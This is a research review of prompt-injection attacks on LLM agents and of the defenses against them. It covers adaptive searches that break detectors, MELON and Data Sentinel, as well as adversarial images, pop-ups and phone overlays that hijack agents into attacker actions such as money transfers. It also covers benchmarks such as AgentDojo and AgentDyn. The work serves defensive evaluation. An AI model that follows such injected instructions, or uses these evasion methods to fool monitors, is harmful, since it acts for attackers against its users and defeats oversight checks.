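Nasr and colleagues tested the first two prompting defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work with tools while an attacker controls some of what they read. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the search attack more than 95%. The third prompting defense, RPO, adds a protective prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

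Nasr and colleagues also attacked defenses that rely on fine-tuning. StruQ failed in every case they tried, often because the attacker's text imitated a message from the system's operator. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, failed 100% of the time.

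All three had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Adversarial training had worked better for image classifiers because it searched for new attacks throughout training. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that this is hard to copy for agents because an adaptive search can take hundreds of runs per task, which is too many when training needs thousands of injections.

The detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell known attacks from harmless text. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is not public. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office rules, such as a policy that staff must delete a certain file after changing an appointment. A detector strict enough to catch these would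 also block many genuine messages.

**Secret knowledge.** Two defenses depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. An agent that has not been injected has no reason to take the same actions in both runs, so MELON attributes any matching actions to an instruction in the tools' output.

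The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without a description of the defense. By chance, it found injections that the agent followed only in the first run. With a full description of MELON, the attack succeeded 95% of the time by telling the agent to ignore the injected instruction if its task was to summarize.

The other defense, Data Sentinel, asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. The reinforcement-learning attacker avoided detection by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it. A model asked to judge whether a message was positive or negative instead judged whether it was spam, with over 80% accuracy, and Data Sentinel caught none of the attacks.

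### What the agents' results add

The most striking contrasts depend partly on which model the researchers protected. In the next table, which covers AgentDojo, the attack figures come from 80 cases and the utility figures from the full set of tasks.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini: search attack | Gemini: utility | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
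| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting was measured by adding it to MetaSecAlign, a model that already held the fixed attack to 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. A reader who saw only the 1% figure would credit Spotlighting with protection that came mostly from the model.

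GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped the fixed attack every time, with or without a defense, so a fixed test could not have shown any difference between the defenses. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. That 28-point difference is large for 80 cases, and it doesn't fit well with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defenses make a model no more robust. They note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and they expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) supports that expectation, since it found that measured resistance falls as the attacking model gets stronger.

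PIGuard had the best results on Gemini, but utility fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its protection would last if it blocked fewer legitimate tasks.

### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to find while it worked, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised the text. They did not know the names of the models or whether a defense was in place. Shorter successful attacks earned more points.

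Human attackers produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favors the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The search attack had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

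The contest is strong evidence that successful attacks existed in all 29 scenarios, but much weaker evidence that a skilled person is better than the program. As a group, people did seem to need fewer queries than the program to break the scenarios.

The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded against the PromptGuard detector. PromptGuard probably did not help the attackers, since different people may have entered the two challenges, or entrants may have reused text that had worked in the first. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, which suggests that it made attacking much harder, though it did not stop the attackers.

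### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, regardless of how much computation it took. They accept that a system can be secure because of the computation needed to break it, but only if that exceeds what current technology can provide, as it does with good encryption.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues had argued instead that real attackers have limited resources, so a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the resources an attack requires. They also argued that many systems can't reasonably be expected to resist an attacker with full access. Both standards are reasonable for different purposes. A company deciding whether an agent may move money needs to know whether a determined attacker can defeat its defenses, while a company choosing between two spam filters may care more about the resources an attacker would need.

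Most of the prompting defenses and detectors did poorly even by the second standard. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate how hard the stronger defenses are to attack, but an attacker could still run most of these searches easily.

Against detectors, the search attack had access to the detector's confidence score as well as whether it had raised an alarm. Outside attackers might not have the score, since a company can hide it. The contest partly answers this objection, because its participants got past the detectors without the score. Even under the strictest conditions, they produced 123 successful injections.

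Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense, and followed each defense's original test where they could. This is a fair way to show that a defense can fail, because a real attacker would choose in the same way. The 98% for RPO and the 71% for PIGuard therefore come from different attacks, tasks and models, and the researchers say explicitly that their numbers do not rank the defenses.

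They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their test cases an injection could not have changed the plan. They point out that these designs suit only some tasks and reduce utility. The finding that all twelve defenses failed therefore applies to defenses that leave the model's decisions open to the text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) described it as unknown whether controls outside the model would survive a strong adaptive attack. An earlier, narrower test in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) was encouraging. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups, and the only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which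 leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

### What fixed lists can still test

Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. How well they do so depends heavily on the detector. In their results, PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on Gemini from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26%. The fixed attack is the relevant test for an operator worried about people who copy prompts from the internet.

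A fixed list of attacks can also show that a defense fails. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests jailbreak defenses with publicly circulating prompts and an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in use. It argues that if a defense fails under these conditions, there is no basis for claiming that it withstands stronger attacks.

Some later designers tested their defenses adaptively from the start. *AttriGuard* (2026) gave its attacker a description of the defense and a record of which actions it had blocked. *RAISED* (2026) claims resistance only to static injections. Its designers also ran a published adaptive attack, but in most setups it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They wrote that the attack's failure was not evidence of robustness.

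## Attacks on screen-reading agents at fixed screen positions, 2024–2026

Nasr and colleagues tested text injections. A screen-reading agent also processes images, so an attacker can use the gradient searches that defeated image classifiers to hide a command in a photograph's pixels. In one way this is easier than putting a patch on a road sign, because a screenshot always shows the photograph from the front and without glare. But the website's layout determines where the photograph appears and what is next to it.

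### How an uploaded image can misdirect an agent

At each step, the agent's software takes a screenshot and sends it to a vision-language model, along with the user's request and a record of the agent's earlier actions. The software then looks in the model's reply for a command, such as a click or a web address to open, and carries it out.

Some agents work from the screenshot alone, so the model gives the coordinates of each click. Others first draw a numbered box around every button, link and picture, and the model picks a number. Many of these agents also give the model a text description of everything on the page.

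An attacker with an ordinary account on a shopping site can upload a product photo. Before uploading it, they run projected gradient descent on their own copy of the model to alter the photo slightly, until the model outputs the attacker's command whenever the photo is on the screen. The victim's agent encounters the photo while shopping for something else, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer.

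The model divides a screenshot into small squares before processing it. Moving the photo a few pixels changes how its pattern lines up with those squares, and changing the content around the photo changes what competes with it for the model's attention. An attack built on a single screenshot may depend on both the photo's exact position and its surroundings.

### Pop-ups that know what the user asked for

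*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents with pop-ups that contained only text anyone could read, with no hidden patterns. Each pop-up summarized the user's request in a few words and told the agent exactly where to click. The tests took place in OSWorld, where agents operate desktop software, and VisualWebArena, which has working copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. Five models, tested in three setups, clicked on the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where it appeared.

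Few real attackers would know both the user's request and the pop-up's exact position. Zhang, Yu and Yang therefore changed one part of the pop-up at a time, testing GPT-4 Turbo in OSWorld and GPT-4o in VisualWebArena.

| Pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, numbered boxes | VisualWebArena, numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Request guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
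| Virus alert instead of the request | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| No coordinates or box number | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |

For the agent that had only a screenshot, removing the coordinates cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 11.3%, about the same as giving it random coordinates. The paper describes knowledge of the pop-up's position as relatively unnecessary, but that is true of agents with numbered boxes, because their own software has already labeled the pop-up.

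An advertiser who buys a fixed slot on a page would know where the ad will appear but not what the user will ask the agent to do. The virus alert's 90.0% success rate against the screenshot-only agent is a reasonable estimate of how often that attacker would succeed. An attacker who knew neither would probably succeed much less often, but the researchers never tested that case.

They also counted clicks per step, which can hide how often an attack eventually works. In one test, they reminded the agent at every step to ignore pop-ups, then slightly reworded the pop-up in response. The agent clicked the reworded pop-up in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks, compared with 32% of tasks for the original wording.

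### A seller's photo in VisualWebArena

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, let the attacker control much less of the screen. They wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena in which the attacker was a seller or a forum user who controlled one picture that covered less than 5% of the page. The attacker could change each of the picture's color values by at most 16 steps out of 256.

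The success rate depended on how the agent processed images. Some agents send every picture on a page to a small captioning model and pass the captions to the main model. The captioner's weights were public, so Wu and colleagues could alter a photo until the captioner wrote the attacker's instruction instead of a description. This worked 67% of the time with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o.

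The captioner looks at each picture separately, so a picture's position on the page hardly matters. The attack was much weaker when GPT-4o had to look at the pictures itself, succeeding 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it worked without captions. The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's weights, so they used CLIP, a family of public models that match images with text, to make the altered photos.

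To find out why the full page was so difficult, the researchers put an altered picture on a blank background, followed by three ordinary ones. The attack succeeded 29% of the time when the pictures were small compared with the screen and 55% when they were large. Adding text that described the original picture reduced these figures to 13% and 38%. The altered picture always came first, so the test measured the effects of size and text but not position.

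Wu and colleagues started every agent on the page with the altered picture, because the attack cannot work on an agent that never sees it. The 67% success rate therefore applies only to agents that have already reached that page and does not account for how often agents would get there.

The study also compared attackers who did and did not account for a defense. Adding a second model to check the agent's work cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 31% to 25% when the checker received only a clean caption. When the checker also received the altered caption, the success rate rose to 36%, higher than with no checker.

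### Patches on a desktop and in a social feed

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that use Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models to operate Windows computers. They placed "malicious image patches," which covered about one-seventh of the screen, either in the center of the desktop wallpaper or as the picture in a social media post. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote out a short harmful program exactly.

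The researchers began with patches built for one screenshot and one user request, which worked every time on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, they worked between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the patch and on how randomly the model chose its words. They never worked on new screenshots, even though the patch was in the same place and only the desktop icons or the other posts had changed.

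Aichberger and colleagues then built each patch using 12 screenshots and 12 requests together. This applies the idea of expectation over transformation, with different screens in place of different camera angles. The search took at least 20,000 steps, compared with 3,000 or fewer for a single screenshot. On 12 new screenshots with new requests, the patches worked every time when the model always produced its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when its output was more random.

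The patch never moved. Desktop icons changed places but did not cover it, and the altered post was always at the top of the feed. A fixed position is a reasonable assumption for the wallpaper, because its maker decides what goes in the middle. But an ordinary social network user can't ensure that their post is the first one a stranger's agent sees.

The attacker also has to know which model the agent uses. A single patch built for three Llama models worked on all three but largely failed on a fourth from the same series.

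### Pages that change between visits

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com and found the same product photo in two different places, surrounded by different products. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, they argued that earlier studies had tested attacks on pages that were far too stable, and proposed what they called a dynamic-environment threat model.

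The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary user who can upload a picture but cannot edit the site. They cannot control or reliably predict where the picture will appear or what will surround it, and they don't know the victim's request or what the agent has done so far. They do know the site's general design, which changes slowly, and they have white-box access to the agent's model. They want to make the agent open a web address of their choice.

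To prepare for many possible pages, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a simulator. They gave the code of a real page to GPT-4o, which removed the products or posts and left a template with the site's layout and styling. They checked the template and had GPT-4o correct it over several rounds. They also collected an average of more than 5,000 real items per site, such as product photos with their titles and prices. The simulator fills the template with randomly chosen items, puts the attacker's picture somewhere among them and takes a screenshot. Another model then writes a request a user might plausibly make on that page.

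The Chameleon attack generates a new page at each of 5,000 search steps and adjusts the image to make the agent more likely to output the attacker's command on that page. It can change each color value by up to 32 out of 255, about twice as much as Wu and colleagues allowed.

Varied pages did not solve the whole problem, because other things on the page often drew the model's attention away from the picture. As the model writes each word, it gives every part of the screenshot a weight that determines how much that part influences the word. Chameleon averages these weights over the model's reply, using the last layer of the network, and minimizes

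error on the attacker's command + 0.3 × (average weight outside the picture / average weight inside it).

The second term falls when the model concentrates on the picture. This term uses averages, so a small picture isn't penalized for covering less of the screen.

### Weak attacks and vulnerable agents

The researchers tested four models on six shopping, social media and music sites, with 1,200 simulated screenshots per site. They compared Chameleon with their own versions of two earlier methods. The first, based on Wu and colleagues' work, altered the picture without regard to the surrounding page. The second, based on Aichberger and colleagues' work, used 12 handmade screenshots for each picture. The table shows average success rates across the six sites.

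| Model | Picture altered without a page | Malicious image patches | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.94% | 5.81% | 26.22% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.26% | 6.81% | 32.60% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.61% | 8.64% | 16.62% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.42% | 11.10% | 50.07% |

The earlier attacks look much less dangerous than their published success rates suggested, since they rarely worked once the page changed. But testing OS-Atlas with only those attacks might have made the agent seem fairly safe. They succeeded 5% to 7% of the time on changing pages, while an attacker who prepared for such changes succeeded about a third of the time on the same test.

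In the notation used earlier, the published figures were s(a0, d, c0) and the 6.81% is S(a0, d). The maximum of S(a, d) is at least 32.60%, so the old attack understated the agent's weakness by at least 25.79 percentage points. Varying the page corrected the error caused by testing on a fixed page, but this understatement became visible only because somebody also built a better attack.

The size of the first error is harder to determine because Zhang, Li and colleagues did not run the earlier methods on a fixed page with these four models, which leaves no baseline for the 5% to 7%. The original studies used other models, other commands and, for the 67%, a separate captioner, so their figures would have differed from these even if no picture had moved. Wu and colleagues measured only 10% without captions.

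The new version of the malicious image patches may also have been weaker than the original. The paper lists a setting of 5,000 search steps, while Aichberger and colleagues needed at least 20,000 to make patches that worked across screens. The clearest evidence that surroundings matter still comes from Aichberger and colleagues, who found that the same patch at the same position fell from 100% success to zero when the rest of the screen changed.

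### Testing on the simulator's own pages

Chameleon had an advantage over the other two methods because the same simulator produced its practice pages and the test pages. The two sets used different pictures and requests, but each site had just one template, so the test varied the page's content and the position of the attacker's picture but not the page's design. A redesigned site or a narrower browser window might weaken the attack.

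This also complicates the study's measurement of how much the simulator helped. When the researchers replaced the simulator with 100 hand-collected screenshots, Chameleon's average fell from 32.60% to 16.68% on OS-Atlas and from 50.07% to 34.03% on LLaVA. They attribute the drop to fewer and less varied pages. Part of it may also come from training the attack on one kind of page and testing it on another. A test on newly collected real screenshots would have separated the two explanations.

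Removing the attention term caused a smaller drop, to 28.04% on OS-Atlas and 42.62% on LLaVA, both still far above the older methods' results. Most of Chameleon's improvement therefore seems to come from preparing for varied pages.

The scoring probably made the attack look weaker than it was. An attempt succeeded only if the agent's command matched the attacker's exactly, so an extra space or an added "www" counted as a failure, even if the browser would have opened the same site.

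White-box access matters more. Chameleon pictures built on one model often worked on its close relatives. On one site, pictures built on OS-Atlas succeeded 19.17% of the time against Qwen2-VL, the model OS-Atlas is based on. No picture carried over to or from LLaVA, which has a different design and training data. The 50.07% for LLaVA therefore applies to an attacker who knows that the victim uses LLaVA. The study did not test the large commercial models whose weights are secret.

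In most of the study, the agent saw one screenshot with a randomly chosen list of earlier actions and gave one answer. The researchers also let an agent control a browser from start to finish on a copy of a music site. The agent opened the playlist the user had asked for when the picture was clean, but went straight to the attacker's page when the picture was altered. This shows that a wrong answer can become a wrong action. However, this test, the most realistic in the study, used a static website with one layout and a fixed order of items, which is the kind of page the researchers criticize others for using.

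### The random-noise defense

One of the three defenses Zhang, Li and colleagues tried, telling the agent to ignore malicious instructions, made almost no difference. Another used a second model to check each action before the agent took it. This cut the attack success rate against OS-Atlas on one site from 43.75% to 36.42%, but it also blocked some legitimate actions.

The defense that worked had the website add random noise to every uploaded picture, changing each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On the social network RedNote, this cut Chameleon's success rate from 60.75% to 11.84% against LLaVA and from 26.42% to 1.09% against OS-Atlas. The paper describes the defense as highly effective, and the only drawback it reports is that the noise visibly spoils the pictures.

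The attack in this test did not account for the noise, although expectation over transformation had defeated randomized image defenses in 2018. Chameleon already draws a new page at every step, so also adding new noise to the picture would have been a small change, but the paper reports no such attempt. The 11.84% result measures how well noise stops a picture made for a site without noise, and an attacker who knew about the defense might do much better.

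The researchers varied the page but kept the attack the same. The paper finds the same error in earlier work, but here it inflates the results of a defense.

If the site adds different noise to every upload, an attacker might not need a new search. They could upload the same picture many times, giving the attack a new chance each time.

The objection about picture quality is also hard to reconcile with the attack. Chameleon may change each color value four times as much as the noise does, yet the paper describes the attacker's changes as imperceptible and the noise as an obvious loss of quality. Two patterns of the same strength can differ in visibility, but the study included no human comparison of the attacker's changes and the noise.

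### Scoring the click

A year later, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer attack with Chameleon. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The agents chose from a labeled list of items, and an item's label can change when the page does. An image that always makes the model answer "3" therefore works only while the attacker's item is labeled 3.

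Like Chameleon, WebMirage rearranges the page during the search, but it also updates the label that the picture should make the model choose. It analyzes the agent's code to find which words of the model's reply the software uses, and ignores the rest. This reduced the text the search had to control by an average of 87.4%.

On the page arrangements used in the search, WebMirage succeeded 85.4% to 96.2% of the time, depending on the agent. Chameleon succeeded 16.6% to 18.4% of the time, and the method of Wu and colleagues 8.9% to 15.6%. With the agent SeeAct, WebMirage's success rate fell only slightly over a whole task, from 90.0% for getting the agent to click to 86.9% for getting it to finish the purchase or booking.

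Chameleon's low score partly reflects how Han and colleagues set it up. They allowed it half the color change it had originally used and gave it one fixed label as its target. In its own study, the target was a web address, which stays the same wherever the picture appears. Chameleon was therefore at a disadvantage in this test, much as malicious image patches had been in the earlier test where Chameleon beat them.

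The large gap still shows that Chameleon's results were not an upper limit on the danger. But WebMirage required an attacker who knew both the agent's code and its model. Its simulated pages only moved the picture among places of similar size and changed the pictures in the other places. WebMirage was least successful on home-services sites, where the pictures were often smaller.

Han and colleagues also tested defenses designed specifically against WebMirage. These reduced its success only when they also made the agent substantially worse at ordinary tasks.

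### Interruptions on a phone

All of these attacks were already on the page when the agent looked at it, but on a phone, a message or window can appear halfway through a task. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes 110 test cases on emulated Android phones running 14 apps. In 75 of them, a fake text message or a window drawn over the app interrupted the agent. Another 24 tested whether the agent would refuse a harmful request from its own user, and 11 tested how it handled sensitive information already on the phone.

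When the agent takes a certain action, such as opening a particular app, a helper program on the phone displays the fake message or window. The case reviewers made sure that the attacker's text did not depend on the user's request, which removes one of the advantages that Zhang, Yu and Yang gave their pop-ups. But the test can display a fake window just as the agent is about to enter private data, and a stranger sending a text message would rarely manage that timing.

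Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded fully, partly or not at all. Chen and colleagues then calculated a vulnerability rate:

(full successes + partial successes) / (all cases − cases where the agent failed without being deceived).

The rate ranged from 16.43% for GPT-5 to 56.25% for UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small model trained to operate screens. Most of the other models had rates between 40% and 55%. Interruptions were the most effective of the three kinds of attack.

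Leaving out ordinary failures stops an incompetent agent from looking secure, but it makes the rates hard to compare. Attacks succeeded fully or partly in 36 cases against each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and UI-TARS-7B-SFT. Gemini's vulnerability rate was 40% and UI-TARS's was 56.25%, because the rates exclude the 20 cases Gemini failed on its own and the 46 UI-TARS failed. The remaining cases also differ between the models, and one model's set may be easier to attack than the other's.

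Having agents review their own actions lowered the vulnerability rate from 54.87% to 48.75% for GPT-4o and from 41.67% to 34.62% for a chat version of GPT-5. With only 110 cases, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The test also used the same attacks with and without the review step, so it doesn't show whether a message written to fool the reviewer would cancel the gain, as such a message did for the checker in VisualWebArena.

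*GhostEI-Bench* varies the moment of the attack but keeps its wording fixed. The 2026 benchmark AdaptiveVPI adapts the attack but keeps the page backgrounds fixed. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) hides its injections in the content of Android apps and leaves out pop-ups, notifications and overlays. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), researchers attacking phone agents had generally found places for their injections by hand and written each injection individually.

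## Agent benchmarks with tasks that change as they run, 2024–2026

Every message that interrupts an agent in GhostEI-Bench comes from an attacker. In ordinary work, many interruptions are legitimate, such as a shop asking for a one-time password at checkout or a colleague's email explaining the next step. A defense that stops the agent from responding to these makes the agent useless, but researchers will notice this only if their test tasks include legitimate interruptions. The tasks in the most widely used benchmark for prompt injection against agents included very few.

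### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments for agents: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agents work through tools, which are functions that read or change data. Each environment keeps its data, such as emails and calendars, in a state that the tools can change, so if an agent adds a calendar event, it will find the event there later.

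A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is something the attacker wants, such as a transfer to their own account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases.

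The data contain placeholders for the attack text in content the agent must read for the user's task, such as an email or web page. A short program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

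The standard attack in AgentDojo is an "important message" that tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time when the message included neither the user's name nor the model's, 47.7% when it included both correctly, and about 23% when one of the names was wrong. Injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%.

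### Four meanings of "dynamic"

Debenedetti and colleagues call AgentDojo dynamic both because the agent's actions change the environment and because other researchers can add tasks, defenses and attacks. They considered a fixed set of attacks a poor test. But the benchmark comes with fixed attack text, and according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), most later defenses were tested by their designers only against such text. That paper calls AgentDojo "inherently static" in one passage and a dynamic environment in another. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first refers to the attacks and the second to the data.

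At least four things can change in a "dynamic" test. In AgentDojo, the state of the environment changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues simulated shopping pages whose layout changed because products moved between visits. The task changes if the agent learns only midway what it has to do next. The attacker can also change the injection in response to the agent or its defense.

A test can vary the attack while keeping the tasks fixed. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) did this with AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replacing its attack with automated searches. A search in which a language model rewrote the injection succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small model, Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for a version of GCG.

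### The shortcuts in AgentDojo

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. In the rest, the agent can follow its initial plan. When a user asks it to pay the bill in a named file, for instance, it can tell immediately that it needs to read the file and send the money. A defense can make the agent commit to those two steps and refuse all others. This blocks an injection that asks for another action, and the agent still pays the bill.

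A second shortcut is to ignore every instruction in the content the agent reads. This does little harm in AgentDojo, where such content rarely includes helpful instructions. On a real website, however, the agent has to follow third-party instructions such as a request to log in before checking out.

Debenedetti and colleagues had foreseen the first problem. One defense they tested, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, then removes the rest. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading data while the attacker's task required changing something. They warned that the filter would fail when the agent could not choose its tools in advance, and suggested adding harder tasks of that kind.

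*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving a GPT-4o mini agent a fixed plan on AgentDojo cut the attack success rate from 30.67% to 2.14%, but also cut utility from 63.55% to 43.22%. If only 6 of the 97 tasks need a new plan, those tasks explain at most about 6 of the 20 percentage points of lost utility. Most of the loss must have come from plans that were wrong or too strict. AgentDojo could therefore expose bad plans, but it could barely test what happens when a reasonable plan becomes outdated.

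### What AgentDyn changes

AgentDyn is built on AgentDojo's framework and has 60 user tasks, 20 in each of three environments (shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life). Each user task is paired with every injection task in its environment. There are 28 injection tasks across the three environments, which gives 560 cases. Every user task requires the agent to replan and to read at least one helpful third-party instruction.

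The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications in AgentDojo. The agent has about 33 tools instead of 20. The environment responds to more of the agent's actions, such as by sending an invoice to the inbox after the agent fills in a web form.

Li, Wen and colleagues also moved some of the injections. They object to an AgentDojo placeholder in the main text of a personal website belonging to Dora, a harmless acquaintance. Dora would not attack her own visitors, they argue, so a defense cannot distinguish whether the text expresses her wishes or an attacker's. On its web pages, AgentDyn puts the injection in an advertising banner, where an outsider could plausibly buy space. This is a fairer test of defenses that consider an instruction's source.

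### One purchase under five defenses

A hypothetical purchase, modeled on AgentDyn's password scenarios, shows why replanning is hard for defenses. A user asks the agent to buy the lamp in their shopping basket. The obvious plan is to open the basket and check out, but at checkout the shop requires account verification and emails a one-time password. The agent now has to open the inbox, find the password, submit it and check out again, although the user never mentioned email.

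The tool filter probably leaves the agent without access to the inbox, because email seemed irrelevant when the model chose its tools. The agent may interpret the shop's message correctly but be unable to act on it.

CaMeL splits planning and reading between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). The other reads untrusted content but can only supply values for the program, such as a price. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks tool calls against security policies. Text in the shop's reply cannot add a step to the program, so it can't inject a new action or tell the agent to fetch the password. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation when untrusted data determine which actions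 the task needs.

The planner could write a branch that opens the inbox if the shop asks for a password. Foerster and colleagues used this approach for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. A planner can predict common events such as password requests and cookie notices, but not the contents of a colleague's to-do list. Branches also give attackers a new way to steer the agent, because a fake cookie notice can trigger a branch already in the plan.

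*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let an agent's permissions change during a task without letting an attacker change them. A language model writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, and an ordinary program blocks any call the rules don't allow. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules, and a logic solver checks whether they would permit anything new. Restrictions take effect automatically, but additional permissions need approval. In the lamp purchase, opening the inbox would probably need approval. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues approved all such requests automatically, to represent a careless user.

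DRIFT starts with a list of expected tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. It also allows unplanned calls that only read data, such as opening the inbox. If an unplanned call would change data or contact someone else, a language model judges whether it serves the user's request. If the model decides it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user, which counts as a refusal in its designers' tests. Another model removes instructions that conflict with the user's request from the agent's memory. With DRIFT, the agent could read the password and would have a reasonable chance of being allowed to submit it.

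A detector has a different problem, because the shop's message is an instruction in untrusted text. If the detector discards it as an injection, the agent does not receive the explanation for the failed checkout.

### The loss of utility

The table shows AgentDyn's results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Type | Defense | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
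|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| Detector | ProtectAI | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% |
| Detector | PromptGuard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| Fine-tuning | Meta SecAlign | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |
| System-level | Tool filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
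| System-level | CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| System-level | Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
| System-level | DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |

The prompting defenses preserved utility but stopped few attacks. Prompt Sandwiching's 10-point gain in utility without an attack amounts to only six tasks, so it may be due to chance.

ProtectAI and PIGuard blocked so many helpful instructions that the agent could finish almost no tasks. PromptGuard 2 did not interfere with the agent when there was no attack. But when it detected an injection, it discarded the tool's entire output, including information the agent needed, so even a correct detection could make the agent fail the task.

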